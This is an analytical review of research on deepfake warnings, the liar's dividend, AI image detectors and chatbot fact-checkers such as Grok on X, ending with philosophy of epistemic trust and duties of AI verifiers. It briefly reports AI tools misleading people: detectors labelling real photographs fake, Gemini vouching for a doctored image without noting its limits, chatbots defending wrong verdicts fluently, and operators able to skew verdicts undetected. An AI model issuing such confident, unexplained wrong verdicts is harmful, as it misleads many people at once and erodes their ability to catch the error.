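In the first experiment, the witness had either a British or an Indian accent. Based on earlier research on prejudice against foreign accents, Spearing and colleagues expected British viewers to believe the Indian-accented witness less, but the viewers believed her more. The researchers suggest that viewers could more easily hear flaws in synthetic speech when the accent was familiar. The warning was about equally effective with both accents.

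In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction lowered guilt ratings, but it also made the warning less effective. Together, the warning and the unflattering introduction removed only about half of the effect the deepfake had with a respected witness and no warning.

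If the video is fake, the witness's record should be irrelevant, because she never made the accusation. The warning and the attack both gave people reasons to reject the same testimony, but neither identified the driver. Spearing and colleagues think this may be why the accusation kept some influence. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by offering some participants another suspect.

Attacking the witness's credibility would also be a poor remedy in practice, because when a deepfake shows a real person, the attack harms someone whose likeness the forger has already misused.

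### Wrong warnings on real videos

Clark and Lewandowsky also put the specific warning on real videos, as happens when a platform acts on a detector's false positive. In the second experiment, people who saw the real confession after this warning rated its fakeness at 0.97, compared with −0.18 for those who saw the generic warning, a statistically significant difference. In the third experiment, the fakeness rating was −0.39 with the specific warning and −0.60 without any warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The guilt rating was 1.56 with the warning and 2.00 without it, also not a significant difference.

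The two experiments may disagree less than these results suggest, because they used different comparisons. Compared with no warning, the wrong warning raised the fakeness rating by 0.64 points in the second experiment and 0.21 in the third. With its margin of error, the third experiment's estimate ranges from about −0.4 to +0.8, which includes 0.64, so the true effect could have been the same in both.

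The videos could also have made a difference. Without a warning, viewers leaned slightly towards thinking the hidden-camera recording of Carter was fake, but leaned towards thinking Palmer's video was real. A wrong warning may be more convincing on footage that already looks suspicious. If so, wrong warnings would do the most damage to unclear recordings made in difficult conditions, which are also the ones people have most reason to check.

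### Warnings that create general distrust

The generic warning did not significantly change whether people thought either version of the Carter video was fake, but it lowered the guilt rating by 1.41 points for the deepfake and by 0.69 for the real video. It seems to have made people more reluctant to draw conclusions from a video even if they hadn't decided it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding generic warnings for this reason.

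Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found a similar problem in *The negative consequences of informing voters about deepfakes* (2022). The study's general warning about deepfakes made participants more likely to disbelieve the videos shown with it, whether real or fake, according to Lewis, Vu and colleagues in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023). Participants could not tell an authentic video of a politician from a deepfake of a nearly identical one, so the warning gave them a reason to be suspicious without helping them identify the fakes.

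Lewis and colleagues tested a more definite warning with 1,093 people in the UK. One group watched five genuine clips of the actor Tom Cruise, and another watched four of these and a deepfake. About a third of each group noticed something out of the ordinary (34.1% and 32.9%), so the deepfake did not make people more suspicious. Another 365 people were warned that at least one clip was a deepfake, watched the same clips as the second group, and then chose which ones they thought were fake.

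Only 21.6% of this group chose the deepfake alone. Another 45% chose more than one clip, and the rest chose a single genuine one, so more than three quarters judged at least one real video to be fake.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made people more sceptical of all the clips, but ordinary mistakes could also explain the result. If someone judges each clip correctly 65% of the time and the errors are independent, they will call more than one of the five fake about 69% of the time. The phrase "at least one" also encouraged people to choose several. No unwarned group answered the same question, so the experiment can't show that the warning increased distrust. Most people, though, couldn't find the fake just from being told that one was present. They wouldn't have needed to search if the warning had been on the deepfake itself.

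People also doubt real pictures even when they have seen no warning. In the news-article experiment by Adena and colleagues, people who saw a genuine photograph without a credit were about as likely to say later that it was AI-generated (47.2%) as people who saw the matching AI image without a label (45.8%). With a credit, the figure for the genuine photograph was 42.9%, and with a label, the figure for the AI image was 51.6%.

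The survey required a yes or no answer, so people with no idea had to guess. It had also screened participants with a question about their use of language models, which may have put AI on their minds. These figures therefore don't mean that nearly half of the public firmly disbelieves news photographs.

Such doubts could still hurt the news outlet. People who thought the image was AI-generated rated the outlet's quality lower, even when the photograph was real. Some of them may have suspected the picture because they already disliked the outlet. To test whether the belief itself lowered ratings, Adena and colleagues used a randomly assigned AI label that made people more likely to think the image was artificial. Their estimates suggest that it did, although they found no clear effect on demand for the outlet's newsletter. The method assumes that the label affected ratings only by changing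 beliefs about the image. That assumption may not hold, because at least one participant took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron used the term "liar's dividend" in 2019 for the benefit a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can gain this benefit in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In five experiments, more than 15,000 Americans learned about real scandals over insensitive or embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians. Some then read a false denial that the researchers had written.

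The denials used two strategies. One appealed to uncertainty by suggesting that nobody can know what is true when so much information is false. The other blamed political opponents to rally supporters. Two of the experiments presented the scandals as either text or video, and compared each denial with no response from the politician. The table shows the change in support for the politician in standard deviations.

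| Strategy | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Blame opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 | Not significant | +0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Either denial reduced this to 32–34%. The denials were much less effective against video. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because politicians denied the text stories but had to allege that the video was a deepfake.

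One denial did work against video in 2022. Only 8% of participants that year had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in 2021, which may have made the denial more believable. The experiment also ran just after the midterm elections, when people may have been more willing to defend their own party. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

In a further experiment, politicians who called a scandal story misinformation gained more support than those who apologized, and at least as much as those who simply denied it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from denying the story at all, and the experiments don't establish that deepfakes or "fake news" are the reason such denials work. The misinformation claims did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some people may have supported the politician while still believing the story. The claims also did not generally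 lower trust in the media.

A more recent experiment suggests video may no longer offer as much protection. For *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026), Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people, recruited through German-language social media and a survey platform, a real clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words. Participants imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale, they rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. The deepfake claim also made them more likely to think the video had been manipulated.

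This result is compatible with the earlier video experiments because an apology, unlike silence, confirms the accusation. The gap could therefore reflect the harm done by apologizing more than the benefit of lying. The researchers' own analysis supports this reading. Of the 1.22-point advantage in leadership ratings, only about 0.20 points were linked to a stronger belief that the video was manipulated. Participants also had no prior knowledge of the politicians and could not vote for them. Grohmann and colleagues argue that this unfamiliarity was useful, because half of the videos in the earlier experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to deny.

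### When a detector supports the denial

When a detector wrongly labels a real image as AI-generated, people who deny the image is real can present the result as independent evidence. 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* documents a case from October 2023, when Israel's official Twitter account posted a photograph of what it described as the burnt body of a baby killed in the Hamas attack. A free detector labeled the photograph AI-generated, and people used such results to discredit it. Hany Farid, an expert on image manipulation at the University of California, Berkeley, found no sign that AI had created it.

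Farid's finding addressed the photograph's authenticity but did not by itself establish what it showed. At the time, Israeli officials and others were also claiming that Hamas had beheaded 40 babies. 404 Media noted that no public evidence supported that claim and that the White House had withdrawn its own statement about it. People had good reason to doubt the beheading claim, but the photograph was separate evidence, and the detector's verdict was a poor reason to doubt it.

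Human fact-checkers made the same kind of mistake. In October 2023, Poynter (2023) reported that a Community Note on X had wrongly described a graphic image from the war as AI-generated. The note later disappeared. Most of the misleading images and videos that fact-checkers found during the war were real footage from other places or times.

People who want to dismiss a picture can also try several detectors and cite whichever one labels it fake. War photographs are easy targets because they often have qualities that can cause false positives, as ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard. The Oman Observer's *What's real anymore?* reports that conspiracy theorists who dismissed the real video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a café cited a detector that had labelled it AI-generated, although other tools had labelled it real.

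Some people misjudge whether images are authentic even without a detector. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes photographs that Erfan Kouchari took for an Iranian state-affiliated news agency after a strike on Tehran on 1 March 2026. An X user posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and claimed the photographs were very likely AI-generated. Two specialists who examined the heatmaps said they did not look like normal forensic results, and one thought AI had generated the heatmaps themselves.

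Better evidence was already available. A second photographer had captured the same scene seconds later from another spot. Kouchari also posted his original photographs beside the heavily edited versions, and both sets showed the same people in the same positions. He wrote that he didn't expect this to convince his accusers, and later deleted the post.

A few days later, an account that presented itself as a research institute used real forensic methods to cast doubt on a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran. One method, error level analysis, compares how parts of an image respond to compression. The account applied it to a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original file, so the result could reflect compression from the screenshot and could not show whether the photograph was authentic. The account's thread received more than 600,000 views on X.

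anlen and Alimardani recommend that photo agencies attach Content Credentials to their pictures. These could let readers trace a photograph to its source, but they would not persuade someone who already distrusts that source, as many people had reason to distrust Iranian state-affiliated media.

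## What changes when people routinely ask an AI what is real

Most experiments on authenticity verdicts last a single session. A person who spends months asking a chatbot about doubtful pictures might learn what to look for or get out of practice at judging them alone. If most people ask the same chatbot, they may also make the same mistakes at the same time.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 67 people in the US and UK. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged them again. They then judged four new items without help. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, searched the web for the headline and examined the image for signs of AI generation.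 The researchers instructed it to persuade people of the right answer.

Accuracy rose an average of 21.3 percentage points after the conversations. People who started out wrong changed their answer 81% of the time, compared with the 34% that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. The chatbot's record was unusually good because the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong.

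People's accuracy on new items they judged alone after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all the drop came from people accepting fakes as real. The study's design can't establish that AI makes people worse at spotting fake news, although press coverage has presented the result as evidence that it does.

No comparison group did the same task without a chatbot, so boredom or fatigue could explain the fall. The 49 remaining items were spread over three sessions, and even a random split of so few items can leave one session with harder fakes. Attrition is a smaller problem. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded ten who failed attention checks. The analysis follows the same 67 people throughout, so a change in who took part can't explain the fall, though people who finish such a study may differ from those who quit.

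If people had lost skill, they should also have done worse at the start of the later sessions, before talking to the chatbot. Accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a margin of error running from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, give or take about 12 points by a rough calculation from the published figures. Participants had discussed only eight news items with the chatbot by the start of the last session, which is very little use to cause a loss of skill. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness right after using the AI explains part of the result.

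The study gives better evidence that people didn't learn. Their unaided accuracy at the start of a session did not clearly improve, although the researchers classed 27% of participants as having come to believe that the AI was teaching them. These classes are loose, however. The researchers use one participant's remark about having been "fairly passive" to illustrate both a group that grew sceptical of the AI and a group that grew dependent on it.

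In MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Danry argues that an AI that gives direct answers fosters reliance, while one that asks questions helps people learn. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions were somewhat better at detecting fakes on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29, p = 0.047). But the researchers coded 21 conversational strategies, and with that many comparisons, about one would reach the usual significance threshold by chance.

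MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* also reports that people did worse alone when the chatbot gave the answer away immediately. One correlation behind this claim uses people's accuracy before they talked to the chatbot in each session, so the chatbot may have been quicker to give answers to people who were already getting items wrong. A proper test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives answers.

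### Learning from the right answer

Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, tried a simpler form of teaching. Their 110 participants judged 40 videos, half of them deepfakes, and learned after each judgement whether the video was real. They then judged the same videos again in a different order. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. With a second set of 40 videos, it rose from 59.5% to 68.2%. People caught more fakes the second time and wrongly rejected about as many real videos.

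These gains are small, considering that anyone who remembered the feedback would have scored 100%. People changed their answer on 27.6% of the videos in the first set. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that they corrected about 44% of their wrong answers but changed about 18% of their right ones, even though they had just learned those were right. In the second set, the corresponding estimates were about 51% and 20%.

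The two studies measured different things, so their opposite results don't necessarily conflict. Rani and colleagues found a decline when they tested people on new items, where memory can't help. The improvement that Hashmi and colleagues found was on repeated items, so their participants may have remembered particular videos without getting any better at judging others. Their study also had no group that watched the videos twice without feedback. It therefore remains unclear whether regular use of a verdict tool builds or erodes skill.

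### Grok and Perplexity on X

X users who doubt a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the chatbot built into X, answers publicly beneath the question. The company Perplexity has offered a similar chatbot account on X. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the two accounts between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with them. A later version of the paper gives 1,555,275 requests.

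The first version of *Fact-check?* compared chatbots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In an updated comparison with 188 posts and three fact-checkers, Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (59.3%) (Wack and Warren, 2026). Grok's 42% disagreement rate can't be read as an error rate, because the fact-checkers disagreed with each other too often for their verdicts to serve as a reliable answer key. Current chatbots also do well on some established claims. In a comparison reported in *Althea* (2026), ChatGPT with GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on all ten claims tested, and Google's AI Mode on nine.

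Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. On posts that both chatbots rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called a claim true and the other called it false. Republicans and Democrats can therefore get opposite verdicts on the same post from the chatbots they tend to use.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The chatbots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But when the researchers revealed which chatbot had written a fact-check, responses split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. Knowing the source can therefore reduce the benefit of a correct verdict.

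Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Only 5% of the requests that Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic. About 90% were about whether a claim was true, which no watermark reader or AI detector can determine.

When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it called the post true 51.4% of the time. Perplexity's model, given a sample of the same posts, agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones. If these verdicts are roughly right, about half of what people doubt enough to check is accurate. A chatbot can confirm that such posts are accurate, which other systems rarely do. Professional fact-checkers in one large dataset rated only 8% of the claims they checked as true. Community Notes can't display a note that says a post is accurate, although volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in this study.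 Since people tend to be too suspicious of true news, confirming accurate posts may be the most useful thing Grok does.

Grok's other advantage is speed. The median answer came 59 seconds after the question, while the median Community Note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 3.3% of the questioned posts ever displayed a note. But few people see a typical Grok answer. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found a median of 44 views per reply. A Community Note appears on the post itself, so it reaches far more of the people who see the claim.

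### Fewer volunteers, more automated notes

Renault and colleagues noticed that people proposed substantially fewer Community Notes after Grok's launch, and suggested that chatbots may be replacing the notes. As Indicator reported, their paper offers no evidence of a causal effect. In a separate working paper, Zhou and Hou projected the trend from the three months before the launch onto the three months after it, and found that contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Other changes on X at the time could have caused the same drop, and three months is a short basis for predicting what would have happened without Grok.

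Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to get a visible note, after accounting for the posts' popularity and other features. They see Grok and the notes as complementary. But this finding can't rule out that Grok is replacing the notes, because if volunteers lost interest and left, there would be fewer notes on all posts, whether or not anyone had asked Grok about them.

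Community Notes is becoming automated. X began to accept AI-written notes in 2025, and Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that by October, six AI writers run by X dominated the programme. People still rate the notes, and a note appears only if raters with differing views find it helpful. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li, 2026) found that raters who evaluated every note on a post scored the AI-written ones as more helpful than the human ones.

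Good notes haven't led to wide coverage. NewsGuard found that Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). The main concern about automation here is that a programme that drew on thousands of separate volunteers now gets much of its visible output from a few systems, so a flaw in one can affect a large share of the notes.

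### When most people ask the same machine

A simple example shows how one accurate AI changes the pattern of mistakes. Left to themselves, readers in this example judge 60% of items correctly. Then 90% of them start to adopt the verdict of a single AI that is right 95% of the time, while the other 10% go on judging for themselves. The average error is:

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.085

Error therefore falls from 40% to 8.5%, an enormous improvement for the average reader. But on the 5% of items that the AI gets wrong, all of its followers are wrong, and so are 40% of the rest:

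0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.94

About 94% of readers are then wrong together. On the items the AI gets right, only 4% are wrong.

Whether this is worse for the public than before depends on whether readers used to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, a majority of 1,000 readers would have been right about practically every item, and the AI would have introduced a wrong majority on one item in 20. Real readers' errors are less independent, because the same convincing fake fools many people. If a majority used to be wrong about 30% of items, the AI would reduce wrong majorities as well as the average error.

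Shared errors are harder to correct because fewer people notice them. In a family group chat of ten people who judge independently, at least one would almost certainly judge the airport picture correctly without the AI. When the AI is wrong, each member has only a 6% chance of being right, so there is a 54% chance that nobody disagrees with the wrong verdict. A relative who does disagree also has to argue against nine others and the verdict of an AI that is usually right.

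The errors may also fall mostly on one kind of item. If an AI is wrong about 5% of items, and all of its mistakes concern footage from a region that accounts for a tenth of the items, it is wrong about half of that region's footage. People elsewhere would think the tool was excellent. If most of the mistakes were real videos judged fake, people in the region would find their real videos as likely to be rejected as accepted.

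Anyone who configures the AI gains similar influence. The operator can change what 90% of readers believe about an item by adjusting a detector's threshold or a chatbot's preferred sources or instructions. Experiments by He and colleagues showed that politically configured chatbots moved people's trust even when the chatbots' verdicts were wrong. If an operator reversed one correct verdict in every 100, the AI's accuracy would fall only from 95% to 94%, and an ordinary audit would probably miss it. But the share of readers who were wrong about the reversed item would rise from 4% to 94%. Auditors therefore have to check the subjects that someone would have a motive to distort, as well as average accuracy.

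Using more than one AI helps if the systems fail on different items. If the followers divide equally between two AIs, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, the average error stays at 8.5%, but both AIs are wrong on only 0.25% of items. On the 9.5% where just one is wrong, about half of readers are right, so the mistake shows up as a disagreement. In practice, the errors overlap. Yu and colleagues found that most systems accepted many of the same fakes. And if people choose an AI by party, as on X, they may treat a disagreement between systems as another political quarrel.

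### Whether to think for oneself

Philosophers have argued about similar problems with human experts. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig pointed out that even specialists rely on trust for modern knowledge. One of the physics papers he discussed had nearly a hundred authors, none of whom could have checked all the work. Hardwig argued that a layperson who has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim also has good reason to believe the claim, even without knowing the expert's evidence. Insisting on judging for oneself can be irrational, because it replaces a well-informed judgement with a poorly informed one.

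Someone who checks a suspicious picture with a watermark detector can't see the watermark and has to rely on the tool. That reliance is reasonable only if they have good reason to trust it. Alvin Goldman took up this question of trust in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which examines how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence by people qualified to judge it, their interests and biases, and their track records.

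Linda Zagzebski went further than Hardwig in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that if laypeople have good grounds to think they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out themselves, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons on the question, not be weighed alongside them. She adapted this idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. The argument for it is that people who keep weighing will sometimes overrule the authority, and most of those decisions will be mistakes, as they were for the reader who overruled a more accurate machine.

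Jennifer Lackey replies in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) that people should treat an expert as an adviser and weigh the expert's opinion with the rest of their evidence. If they let the expert's word replace that evidence, they have no way to tell when the expert is badly wrong. A traveller standing in a flooded terminal should not believe a chatbot that calls the flood a hoax, however accurate it usually is. Zagzebski could answer that the chatbot has no authority over that traveller, who is better placed to know. But the traveller has to use their own evidence to recognise this, and most cases are less clear.

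Much of the dispute depends on how well people weigh evidence. A reader who weighed every reason correctly would do at least as well on average as one who always deferred, because the first reader would defer whenever that was best. Real readers, however, give their own impressions too much weight. Zagzebski's rule is therefore the better practical guide for someone who has no special knowledge of a picture and is using a tool known to be accurate on pictures of that kind. Lackey's view suits people with relevant knowledge, and cases where nobody has established the tool's accuracy.

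The shared-error example gives another reason for people to keep making their own judgements, regardless of how accurate each person is. If everyone's own reasons disappear, the evidence that could expose a mistake disappears too. A person can accept a detector's verdict and still tell others what made them doubt it. With the airport picture, they can mention that the terminal's roof looks wrong, and someone who knows the building can then check.

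### Whether an AI verifier earns this trust

An AI verifier gives novices only some of the evidence Goldman lists for judging experts. A novice who can't follow an argument between human experts may still notice which side answers objections better. This clue is much weaker with chatbots, which can defend a wrong verdict as fluently as a right one. Experiments have found that such defenses can make a wrong verdict more convincing.

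Agreement among sources is often weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman used the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would agree whether the guru was right or wrong. Agreement among ten checking apps built on the same model adds none either, and agreement between two different chatbots adds little if both rely on the same mistaken news report.

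Independent tests can take the place of appraisals by other experts, but companies change their products faster than researchers can test them, so an assessment from spring may describe a system that no longer exists by autumn. The companies' interests are easier to identify. X owns the platform where a disputed post appears, runs the main AI note writers and offers Grok as a fact-checker there. Google and OpenAI check for marks left by their own generators. These interests are a reason for outsiders to test the systems, though they don't show that any of the companies distorts verdicts.

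Goldman's example of a track record that a novice can check is an expert's prediction of an eclipse. The novice can't follow the calculation but can see whether the eclipse happens. People seldom find out whether a picture forwarded in a group chat was real, so they may use a detector for years without learning how often it was wrong. A watermark reader comes closest to having a track record that people can check, because it answers a narrow question that anyone can test with files of known origin, as Lead Stories did with Gemini. A chatbot that draws on different evidence for every answer is much harder to assess.

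Hardwig's later article, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), adds conditions on the expert's character. An expert has to be truthful, competent and conscientious, and has to know the limits of their own knowledge. A machine has no character in this sense, but it can meet a practical equivalent of the last condition by signaling which cases it can't judge. Gemini failed this test when it said the doctored White House picture was authentic, with no sign that it had consulted the watermark reader.

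### What recordings contribute

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini described two ways recordings support testimony. A recording can directly correct a false account, and the possibility that one exists gives people a reason to be honest and careful in what they report, even if nobody was filming. Deepfakes weaken both effects, since a liar can dismiss a genuine recording and a forger can fabricate a false one.

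Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021) that deepfakes do harm by reducing the information that videos carry. A video carries information about an event to the extent that such a video is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. For example, a video of an official taking a bribe might have a 10% chance of surfacing if the official took one and a 0.1% chance if the official was innocent. The video then multiplies the odds of guilt by 100, and a viewer who thought guilt was 10% likely should move to about 92%. If deepfakes raise the chance of such a video of an innocent official to 2%, the video multiplies the odds by only five, and the same viewer should move to about 36%, even if the video is real.

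A verifier can restore some of a video's value as evidence. If a tool accepts 90% of real videos and only 10% of fakes, a video that passes multiplies the odds by 45, which raises the viewer's confidence to about 83%. But the viewer now depends on a company's word about the recording, which was valuable because it let people check each other's word. If the company is mistaken or dishonest, the viewer needs some other way to find out.

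In response to the more alarming predictions, Keith Raymond Harris argued in *Video on Demand* (2021) that a video's value as evidence has always depended partly on its source. Viewers trust footage from a reliable news organisation more than the same footage from an unknown account. Chrysidis and colleagues found many authentic images on X with wrong captions, which supports his argument because it shows that real recordings can deceive people without any AI. A verdict on authenticity therefore gives viewers only part of what they need. Knowing who filmed the flooded terminal, and when, may be more useful than a detector's score.

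### Duties of an AI intermediary

An epistemic intermediary is a person or system that stands between people and the evidence and tells them what to believe about it. The philosophical arguments suggest what companies that run AI intermediaries owe the people who rely on them.

Authenticity verdicts should make clear what the system checked. Hardwig argues that relying on an expert requires good reason to think the expert has good reasons, and a reader can't tell from the word "fake" alone whether the system read a watermark, searched the web or only looked at the picture. A chatbot's answer should also list any checks it couldn't run.

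They should **report authenticity separately from truth**. A useful answer about the airport picture might be, "Google's AI made this image. The airport's website confirms that the terminal flooded on Tuesday." Answering only "fake" would leave many people wrongly believing that the terminal hadn't flooded. Grok's users mostly ask whether something is true, and a finding about AI origin alone doesn't answer that.

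People need to know a system's uncertainty and coverage because deferring to it is reasonable only where it is more accurate than they are. A system with an average accuracy of 95% may still be wrong about many blurry screenshots if its errors are concentrated there. The operator should publish error rates for each kind of item and the share of generators that its watermark reader covers. The system should give no verdict where it does no better than guessing.

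Companies should also **show the evidence**, so that people can weigh a verdict against what they know. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. If a report is unnamed, readers can't tell whether it is independent of the post being checked.

The duty to correct errors publicly follows from the shared-error example. When 94% of readers are wrong together, few of them will discover the mistake on their own. If the company quietly fixes its system, their beliefs stay the same, because people who already have an answer have little reason to ask again. The company often knows who received the wrong verdict, so it can notify them, and a public log of corrections would give novices the track record that Goldman wanted.

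A wrong verdict can spread and need correcting even if the system never officially issues it. In October 2025, a proposed Community Note wrongly dated footage of a large protest in Boston to 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on it, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

Readers may ignore all this detail. In earlier experiments, people seldom followed links to outside sources, and many misread a missing label even after instructions had explained what it meant. A long list of caveats could also make people give up on a useful tool, or let a company blame users for errors it had disclosed in small print.

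Much of the detail can be useful without reaching every reader. Hardwig's point about the division of labour applies here too, because a few journalists, researchers and rival companies can check the evidence for everyone else. When Lead Stories exposed the fault in Gemini, for example, Google's fix reached every user. Such checks are much harder when a system doesn't show what it examined.

The objection is stronger for the limits that readers need to know to interpret a verdict. Those have to be in the verdict itself, in words that are hard to misread. "No Google watermark found" is as short as "not AI" but is a much weaker claim. Companies can test such wordings by asking readers what they believe about both the picture and the event, and drop the ones that mislead. Disclosure alone can't prevent people from following a wrong verdict that looks certain, so the operator also remains responsible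 for how often the system issues one.
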